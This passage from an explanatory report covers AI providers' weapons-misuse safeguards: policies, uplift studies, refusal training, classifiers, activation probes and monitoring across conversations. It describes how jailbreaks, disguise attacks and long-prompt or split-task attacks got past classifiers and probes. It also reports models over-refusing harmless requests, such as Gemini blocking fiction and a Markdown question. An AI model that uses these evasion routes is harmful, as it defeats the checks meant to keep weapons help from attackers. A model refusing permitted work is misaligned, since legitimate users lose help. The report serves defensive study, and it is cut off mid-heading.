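In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about avian influenza over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to two of its weakest models, which the company judged had given mostly clerical help. In the third case, which concerned orthopoxviruses, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, and the classifiers didn't block it. The reseller had more than a dozen customers, and Anthropic traced its logins to infrastructure shared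 with a group of accounts the company had already banned.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to judge experts' research on new compounds. Anthropic banned these users for using Claude from unsupported countries.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So getting around a provider's access rules is by itself weak evidence that someone is working on a weapon.

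## Setting the rules and training the model to follow them

Before training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a provider has to decide which requests those are. Providers publish most of these decisions in a usage policy, which lists what users may not do, and a safety framework, which sets out how capable a model must become before the provider adds stronger safeguards.

### What users may not do

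OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid users from bypassing their safeguards, but their rules on weapons differ. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the longest list, ranging from conventional arms and explosives to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and including related work such as writing targeting software. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover weapons in a single line. xAI's chatbot, Grok, comes under SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which mentions only biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention weapons, though its bans on helping terrorists and on instructions for making illegal substances would cover many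 requests about them.

| Company | Weapons | Jailbreaking | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed list, including conventional weapons and explosives | Banned without prior authorisation | Adjusted safeguards for approved users; some government contracts |
| OpenAI | One line, including conventional weapons and explosives | Bans circumventing safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing" | Case-by-case approval for particular partners |
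| Google | Not named; general bans on terrorism and illegal activity | Bans circumventing safety filters | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or large public benefit |
| SpaceXSI | Biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons | Banned by name | Official red teams, or written consent |

OpenAI and Anthropic have a specific rule that covers questions about home-made bombs, while Google and SpaceXSI would have to rely on general rules about violence or crime. A specific rule is easier to turn into training examples, and a suspended user can more easily check the decision against it.

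The rules on jailbreaking apply to researchers too. Someone who tests ChatGPT without permission and reports what they find still breaks OpenAI's rules. Anthropic tells users that being blocked doesn't by itself mean they have violated its policy, since its safeguards also stop some legitimate work.

### When a model needs stronger safeguards

Safety frameworks are based mainly on how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which researchers call uplift. A company sets a threshold, tests each new model against it, and applies extra safeguards if the model reaches it or comes too close.

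OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, quotes the definition of High for biology and chemistry: the model gives novices with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. The commentary criticizes this definition because it could mean enabling one novice in 10,000 or all of them.

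Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then applies a set of safeguards it calls ASL-3, which includes classifiers, controls on who gets exemptions from them, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, lists these safeguards among the commitments that apply regardless of what Anthropic's competitors do.

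The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred or so specialists whose expertise they would otherwise need, which is now the main obstacle. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations on its own, because if one company held back while others went ahead, the least careful developers could set the pace. So a model that has crossed the higher threshold may be on sale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic thinks the industry needs.

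Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical" level, at which a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm at a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for significant but less than severe harm. For both levels, Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether to release a model, it may also consider what competitors already offer. If another public model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for one company, but if every company used it, the worst-protected model would lower the standard for all of them.

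xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) refers to thresholds and risk tiers without defining the point at which a model becomes too capable to release with ordinary safeguards. As a minimum, the company teaches Grok to turn down any user who shows a "clear intent to engage in criminal or dual-use activity". In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the equivalent sentence covered only criminal activity that risked severe harm to others. Taken literally, the new wording would rule out a good deal of ordinary biology, which Grok does in fact help with. The word "clear" is a problem in the other direction, since a careful attacker won't make their intent clear. The company does also have filters that check CBRN topics.

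Companies have to make these decisions with little evidence. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of CBRN harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. One response is to act when a company can't rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof. OpenAI did this in cybersecurity. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models as only High, then announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

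Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. They gave a failing grade to xAI, which had fallen from fourth place to seventh. The grades cover much more than weapons, and a company with a good framework can still have a model that is easy to jailbreak.

### Is the information already public?

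The usual objection to withholding this information is that most of it is already in textbooks, journals and videos. Someone determined to find it will look elsewhere, the argument goes, so refusals mainly inconvenience students and scientists. This is partly right about any single fact, and Google partly accepts it, since its threshold counts only the harm that AI would add.

The reply is that a chatbot does more than a book. It can answer a beginner's specific questions, fill gaps the textbook's author assumed no reader would have, and suggest why an attempt failed. It will also do this at any hour without getting tired or suspicious. On this view, the provider should worry more about patient, tailored help than about facts.

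An experiment can test both arguments. If only the information matters, novices with a chatbot should do no better than novices with a search engine. If tutoring matters, the chatbot group should do better, particularly where beginners tend to get stuck.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory test. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had objectives but no instructions for five tasks, which together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

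Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. This is no evidence that AI helped, but with so few successes it is only weak evidence that it didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The partial results support the tutoring argument. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across all the tasks except the first, which was measuring out small volumes of liquid. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group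 completed the step. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The models were often wrong, though. In one task they frequently recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials, so people using them placed orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Much of what beginners lacked was manual skill, which watching someone do the work may teach better than text. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think less of it, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

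The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores, though the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

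Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew whether they had access to AI, which could have affected their effort. Some of these biology novices also had experience testing language models, so they were not new to writing prompts.

The objection that the information is already public therefore fails for questions that someone can answer at a desk, because both groups had the internet and the group with AI did far better. The objection is stronger for laboratory work, where having the answer was only part of the task. The companies' thresholds concern people who succeed in making something, so a high score on a biology exam is not enough to show that a model has crossed one.

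Both studies used models from around mid-2025, which newer models have since overtaken. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation with a researcher among the laboratory trial's authors, notes that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles. A company may have to choose its safeguards months before anyone can measure how much the model helps a beginner. For now, the age of the tested models seems a reason to treat the laboratory result as a lower estimate of what current models could do.

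Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because a trained scientist already has the manual skills and might need help with only one unfamiliar step. Neither experiment measured how much AI helps such scientists, though Anthropic's higher threshold is about teams of them. The experiments also didn't cover explosives, where public information may take a person further with less laboratory skill.

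### Teaching a model to refuse

Training starts from written rules. A usage policy is too brief to cover how a model should answer a nurse's question about a poison or a novelist's about a bomb, so companies write longer guidance on how the model should behave. Anthropic publishes its guidance as a document it calls a constitution.

The simplest method is to train the model on examples. People, or an existing model, write good answers to a large collection of requests. Some are refusals of dangerous requests, and others are full answers to harmless questions that look similar. The model learns to predict these answers word by word, as it earlier learned to predict text from the internet. The harmless examples matter as much as the refusals, because a model trained only on dangerous requests could learn to refuse whenever it saw a word like "toxin".

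Examples can't cover every situation. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version, human graders compare two answers, *A* and *B*, to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the chance of a grader preferring *A* is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

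If the scores are equal, a grader is equally likely to prefer either answer, and if *A* leads by two points, a grader would prefer it about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The developer usually penalises the chatbot for straying too far from its original behaviour, since it may otherwise produce odd answers that score well only because the reward model scores them too highly.

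The chatbot learns the graders' mistakes along with their good judgement. If graders mark down every answer that looks risky but rarely mark down needless refusals, the chatbot learns to refuse when it is unsure. Graders can also reward an answer that sounds responsible but contains something dangerous, and few people are qualified to spot this in advanced biology.

Companies can use AI judges to grade more answers. Anthropic published an early version of this method in 2022, in which a model criticised and compared answers using a list of written principles. An AI judge can grade millions of answers consistently, and a company can change the rules without retraining human graders. But if the judge misunderstands something, it will repeat the error across all the answers affected, so people still need to check samples of its work.

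Later methods teach the model to reason about the rules before it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI described one called deliberative alignment. OpenAI first gives a model requests along with the relevant safety rules, and the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. The company keeps the examples that a judge model rates highly, removes the rules from the prompts, and trains the chatbot on the edited examples. This teaches the chatbot to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply.

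Working out what a message means before deciding how to respond should help the model handle disguised requests. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 inspecting the files attached to a task, finding that they didn't match the user's stated purpose, and refusing. But the model still can't check who the user is, and it can reason from a plausible false story as if it were true.

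A provider can also put rules in the system prompt, as xAI does to reinforce its refusal policy. The provider can change these rules quickly, without retraining the model. They are a weaker protection when used alone, since a user can try to override them.

### From refusing to the safest useful answer

For years developers mostly trained models either to answer a request in full or to decline it. OpenAI changed this with GPT-5 in August 2025, adopting an approach it calls safe completions. The model still refuses some requests outright, but its training focuses more on whether the answer is safe than on whether the user seems to have bad intentions.

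The old approach worked badly for dual-use information. For example, someone who asks a technical question about setting off fireworks may be planning a licensed display or something worse, and the model can't tell which from the message. If it must either answer in full or refuse, it risks helping an attacker or turning away a display technician. A model trained on the newer approach can explain the general safety principles, leave out the details that would be most useful for causing harm, and refer the user to the manufacturer's instructions and the licensing authority.

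In training, an answer that breaks the safety rules gets a penalty, which is larger for more serious violations. Among safe answers, more helpful ones score higher, and a refusal can count as helpful if it gives a reason and offers an alternative. Suppose a grader scores helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two scores. A complete but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a careful general answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

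Mistakes should also do less damage, because a model that takes an attacker for a technician still leaves out the most dangerous details. The approach is less reassuring when an attacker splits a project into many harmless-looking questions. Someone also has to decide how much detail is too much, and a model can get that wrong as easily as it can misread a user's intentions.

The change also makes refusal rates harder to interpret. A model that gives safe, general answers may refuse less often than an older one and still be better protected. Evaluators therefore need to grade the content of answers as well as count refusals.

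### What refusal tests measure

OpenAI's two biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, used severe requests and prepared attacks. Neither measures how often the model turns away harmless users, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on both.

xAI reports a test that measures refusals and ordinary usefulness together. The biology software company LatchBio ran it in the summer of 2026 on several leading models. It has 46 hazardous tasks made to look like ordinary research, with the danger hidden in attached data or mislabelled files, and a set of routine tasks adapted from published papers. A model that reacts only to alarming words will therefore fail in both directions.

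Grok 4.6 had the best result, refusing 59.2% of the disguised hazardous tasks and completing 64.8% of the routine biology tasks. It was the only model to score above 50% on both, but it still failed to refuse about four in ten hazardous tasks and did not complete about a third of the routine ones. Each hazardous task counts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

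LatchBio combines the two rates, *a* and *b*, using their harmonic mean, 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*). This prevents a perfect score on one from making up for a very low score on the other. If a model refuses everything, *b* is zero and the harmonic mean is also zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%. Grok averaged 62.1% across several ways of running the test.

The formula weights a missed hazard and a refused routine task about equally. xAI agrees with that weighting, arguing that needless refusals could delay the detection of an outbreak. A provider more worried about a rare catastrophe would give missed hazards more weight and could rank the same models differently. It helps to look at both rates before the combined score.

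Simpler tests of wrongful refusal use harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process on a computer. Leading models now rarely refuse these questions. Passing such a test shows that a model doesn't refuse just because of a single word, but not that it can help a virologist. To test that, evaluators need real questions from people in the field, and should record unhelpfully vague answers as well as outright refusals. They should also record whether the model or a classifier stopped the answer, because the two problems need different fixes.

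Long conversations need their own test, and a model looks much safer when failures are reported per message than per conversation. If a model answered 99% of messages safely and each message were an independent trial, it would get through a 50-message conversation without a failure only about 60% of the time. In practice the messages aren't independent, so the evaluator has to run whole conversations and record when the first failure occurs in each. In the ADVERSA experiment described earlier, three of the four failures came at the first message, which an average over entire conversations would have hidden.

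### How weak training shows

A model can pass a standard test and still have learned something narrower than the rule. For example, its refusals may depend on the first few words of the answer. If training has mainly taught the model to open with an apology, it may have learned little about what to do once an answer has started differently. Developers can train against this with examples in which the model starts a harmful answer and then stops. Evaluators should still read answers to the end, since some of the harmful answers Franco collected from Fable 5.1 opened like refusals.

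Another sign is a gap in refusal rates between languages. Safety examples tend to be most plentiful in English, and an overall average can hide weaker refusals in other languages. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in English and 80% in a language that makes up 2% of the test, the combined rate is still 97.6%. A provider should translate the same requests into every language its service supports and publish the weakest result alongside the average.

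Evaluators can also test phrasing by writing each dangerous request in ten ordinary ways. A model that refuses nine of them has a 90% refusal rate, but a user can still get the information with the tenth. If the answers vary much, the model has probably learned the wording of its training examples better than the rule behind them. Evaluators need to reword the harmless requests too, because a pharmacist shouldn't have to guess which wording the model will accept.

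Models can also comply with dangerous requests late in a conversation, after a user has complained, flattered or argued with them. A reviewer who finds such a case can send the final request again in a new conversation. If the model now refuses, the earlier messages probably made the difference, and the developer needs to include long conversations in the training examples. If it answers again, the model didn't identify the request as dangerous, and training it further to resist pressure won't help. Because answers vary between tries, the reviewer should repeat the test several times before deciding on the cause.

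## Screening messages and answers

A trained chatbot still answers some dangerous requests, so providers also run classifiers on users' messages and the chatbot's answers. A classifier only produces a score, so it doesn't have to satisfy the user as the chatbot does. The provider can retrain it when the rules change without altering how the chatbot writes.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts that people had written to attack a protected version of Claude. About 16% of the attacks worked on a model with no refusal training, and about 14% on one with it. Adding a classifier to screen the user's message cut the rate to 2%, and a second one to screen the answer cut it to 0.5%. The researchers think the 16% and 14% rates are low because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them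 past the safeguards.

### What to screen and what to do with a flag

A classifier that reads only the user's message can block a request before the model writes anything. But it has to predict what the model will say, and some requests that look harmless lead to harmful answers.

An answer classifier checks the text that could do harm, however the user asked for it. It has to run while the model is writing, because users expect to see text straight away. If it flags a harmful answer late, the user has already read the beginning. It can also miss an answer that the user told the model to disguise. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the message that prompted it, which makes disguises easier to spot.

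The provider also has to choose what screens the messages and answers. A separate language model can judge difficult cases well, but running one on every message is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a monitor as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of the service. The cheap alternative is a probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the numbers the chatbot computes internally as it works.

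When a score passes the threshold, the provider can block the answer, send the exchange to a more careful classifier, switch the user to a weaker model, or let the answer through and record the flag for later review. Blocking prevents harm immediately, but it also refuses harmless users when the classifier wrongly flags them. Later review avoids those refusals but comes too late when one answer could do serious damage.

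### Anthropic's first version

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers started from written rules that the company called a constitution, a separate document from the one that guides Claude's general behaviour. The rules for chemical weapons permitted explaining high-school chemistry but prohibited content on acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers refused too many harmless requests.

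A model without refusal training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translated these examples, reworded them, and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model wrote new attacks. Anthropic added harmless requests from contractors and trained two language models on all of this material, one to judge users' messages and the other to judge answers. When a new danger came up, the company could add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real users to supply them.

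After each token (a word or piece of a word), the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. The service stopped the answer once that estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. The 183 who took an active part spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the company's estimate. They had to find a single method that would get Claude to answer all ten prohibited questions. Nobody got all ten answered, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

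An improved version, with rules about chemical weapons, cut attack success from 86% to 4.4%, as mentioned earlier. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic.

Willison was disappointed that the contest counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Anthropic considered universal jailbreaks the main danger, but its paper also reports the partial successes. Nine of the 113 submissions got more than six questions answered at half detail, though often by making the answers long and general enough to score well.

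Anthropic then opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. No one got all eight questions answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants how well they were doing, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have repaired them on a live service.

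During the first contest, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the answer classifier had flagged the text, and for a while this looked like a universal jailbreak. A provider therefore needs to test the whole service as well as the classifier.

### The 2026 successor

The first version was vulnerable to the reconstruction and disguise attacks described earlier, though these attacks also tend to make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one of these attacks and to 49% with another. Because the loss varied so much, Anthropic expected attackers to find disguises that harmed the answers less.

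The company first replaced the separate classifiers with one exchange classifier, which worked better but took 50% more compute to run. Next it put a smaller classifier in front, so that the exchange classifier had to check only about 10% of traffic. Finally it replaced the small classifier with a probe, which checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a second stage. That stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

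The user doesn't notice when the service sends a message for a second check, which Anthropic compares to escalating a request to a manager. The provider can therefore accept many false positives from a first stage of this kind and set its threshold low to miss fewer attacks.

| Anthropic system | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
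|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, small classifier first | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage, probe first | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. They found no universal jailbreak, but after 30 hours of work they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as a method that got more than five of eight prohibited questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

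The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as easy to break as the one in the first row, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the rewards between tests. The evidence that the third system is more robust is somewhat stronger, because testers found five vulnerabilities when the first system's rate would have predicted about eleven. Even so, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

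Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample. The drop is only about a third when compared with the company's later rebuild of the old design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system refused during a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so it includes any correct refusals.

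### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. These partly reflect what the text is about, including whether it is likely to be harmful. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the list *x* by a learned weight, adds the results together and adds a constant:

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*

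It then converts *z* into a probability of harm, 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*). This probability is above 50% when *z* is positive.

One token can score high by accident, but harmful text should keep scoring high for more than one token. Anthropic therefore trains its probe on the average of *z* over 16 tokens at a time, and uses a running average once the probe is deployed. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the first token alone would imply near-certain harm, but the average is about −1.4, a probability of roughly 20%.

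Training is awkward because each example has one label for the entire exchange, while the probe has to score the exchange as it unfolds. Two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening. Anthropic instead gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. This lets the probe score the opening as harmless without penalty, while heavily penalising a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

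The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation, since the chatbot has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a 27-billion-parameter model, for which a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

Probes also address the problem Wei and colleagues raised in 2023, that a chatbot may decode a disguised message that its cheaper classifier can't. A probe uses the activations produced as the chatbot processes the text, and these may contain signs of the message's meaning if the chatbot has decoded it.

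In Anthropic's tests, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe's and the classifier's scores on attack attempts agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that they make different mistakes, as a provider would want from a second layer. On its own, though, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

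### Google's probes and OpenAI's monitors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of where probes fail. Its probes examine only the user's input to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. The researchers trained their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then hid attacks in prompts that contained whole software projects and often ran to more than 900,000 tokens. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the prompt missed 99% of these attacks, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part in the average. To fix this, they scored every stretch of ten tokens and used the highest result. But using the highest score can also cause more false alarms, since a long prompt has more places where one can occur. One design that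 relied on single peak scores missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier.

| Error in Google's tests | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
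| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks newly disguised by an AI model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Overall, the probe performed nearly as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two worked slightly better than using either alone. The combined system used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining requests, about 8%, to Flash. The error margins are wide, and the researchers don't claim to have found a single best design. Google has since added probes that detect cyber misuse to its public Gemini services.

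Anthropic argues that internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final answer, but in Google's last row, its probe missed twice as many of the new disguises as Flash did. The difference could arise because Anthropic's probe reads every layer and follows the answer as it develops, while Google's reads only the input, at one middle layer. Still, Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt, so a probe without a stronger second stage would be a weak defence against a persistent user.

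The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage screening, described earlier, checks the subject of a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), in a passage that the Anthropic paper quotes, says the first stage for biology was a "fast, topical classifier model". Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intent, so an attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology at all. The drawback is that almost everything a biologist writes goes to the second stage, which takes more computation.

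GPT-5.6, whose classifiers also read the model's internal activity, had mixed results in independent biology testing. After its limited release in June 2026, SecureBio tested it with harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refused more than 90%. SecureBio and OpenAI may draw the line between dual-use and high-risk in different places, so policy differences could explain some of that gap.

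### Why most flags are wrong

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags a conversation, because so few conversations are harmful. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

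It catches 900 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of 99,999,000 harmless ones, which is about 100,000. The share of flags that are right is therefore

900 / (900 + 99,999) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99 of every 100 flagged users have done nothing wrong. At three minutes per flag, checking them all by hand would take about 5,000 hours.

A second classifier could check only the flagged conversations. If it correctly keeps 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones, that leaves 810 harmful and about 1,000 harmless conversations, which a person could review in roughly 90 hours. About 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the second classifier would also miss 90 harmful conversations that the first had caught, so the two stages together would catch 81% of the harmful conversations, compared with 90% for the first stage alone.

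A provider can catch some of those by making the first stage more sensitive. If it caught 99% of harmful conversations and passed on 5% of harmless ones, the same second stage would flag 891 harmful conversations, almost as many as the single classifier caught. But it would also wrongly flag about 50,000 of the 5 million harmless ones it received, and fewer than 2% of the final flags would be correct. To benefit from a sensitive first stage, a provider needs a second stage that is extremely good at clearing harmless conversations.

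Second stages also have a harder task in practice than the 1% figure implies, because the harmless conversations that reach them are those that most resemble attacks, such as a toxicologist's questions. In Google's tests, the probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. A provider should therefore test the second stage on the kind of conversations that will reach it, since a random sample will overstate its accuracy.

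At Anthropic's published rates, its final system would send about 5.5 million of every 100 million exchanges to the second stage and refuse 50,000. If 1,000 of the 100 million were harmful and the system refused all of them, 2% of its refusals would be correct. Nobody outside the company knows the true proportion of harmful exchanges, which could be higher or lower.

The rarity of attacks also affects how designers choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a security question as less than half as bad. These weights are a policy decision about who should bear the consequences of mistakes, and a provider worried about a pandemic would probably choose different ones for biology.

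Even if only 1% of flags are correct, a flag may justify withholding one answer when the subject is dangerous enough and the user can easily rephrase or appeal, but it can't justify banning the user.

### Harmless users who get blocked

A low average refusal rate can still mean frequent refusals for some users. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 messages a day would meet a refusal about once every 100 days, which few people would mind. But if all the refusals fell on the 1% of messages about a subject such as microbiology, 5% of those messages would be refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that the increase in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for general traffic. A provider should therefore publish the refusal rate for people in the affected professions as well as the overall rate.

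In 2026, companies accepted a good deal of disruption to legitimate users. Anthropic broadly blocked biology questions in Fable 5, as described earlier, and OpenAI tightened GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, which then stopped roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. OpenAI admitted that this could cause "friction for benign users" and let people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Its restrictions on Astra went further. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged they would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws.

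Users of Google's Gemini app complained that it refused much more ordinary requests. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects posts written on Google's forums after an app update in late August. Writers said that Gemini blocked fiction that mentioned blood or injury, and one user said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. Some developers reported that answers disappeared partway through even with the adjustable safety settings off. The app's rating in Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

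The AI Downside is an anonymous site devoted to criticism of AI, and forum posts can't establish how often Gemini blocks harmless requests, whether the update was responsible, or which layer was at fault. An answer that vanishes halfway points to a classifier, but a polite suggestion to take a break could come from the model itself. Users usually can't tell the difference, so only the provider's records can show which layer was responsible.

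Falling back to a weaker model is kinder to users than refusing, and it limits what an attacker gains by repeating a request. It works less well for specialists, who often need the stronger model for the questions the classifier stops. Vetted access can help them, but only if they work for an organisation the provider will approve. An independent security researcher or a scientist at a small foreign university may be unable to get it, and rewording an honest question until it gets through will look to the provider much like an attempted jailbreak.

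## Looking for patterns across conversations

A classifier that judges each exchange alone can't take earlier exchanges into account. If a user sends a hundred versions of a prohibited request, the first ninety-nine refusals have no effect on the hundredth decision. A user who spreads a project over several sessions may never send a message that warrants refusal on its own.

In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against thirty victims around the world, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

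### Judging a message with its history

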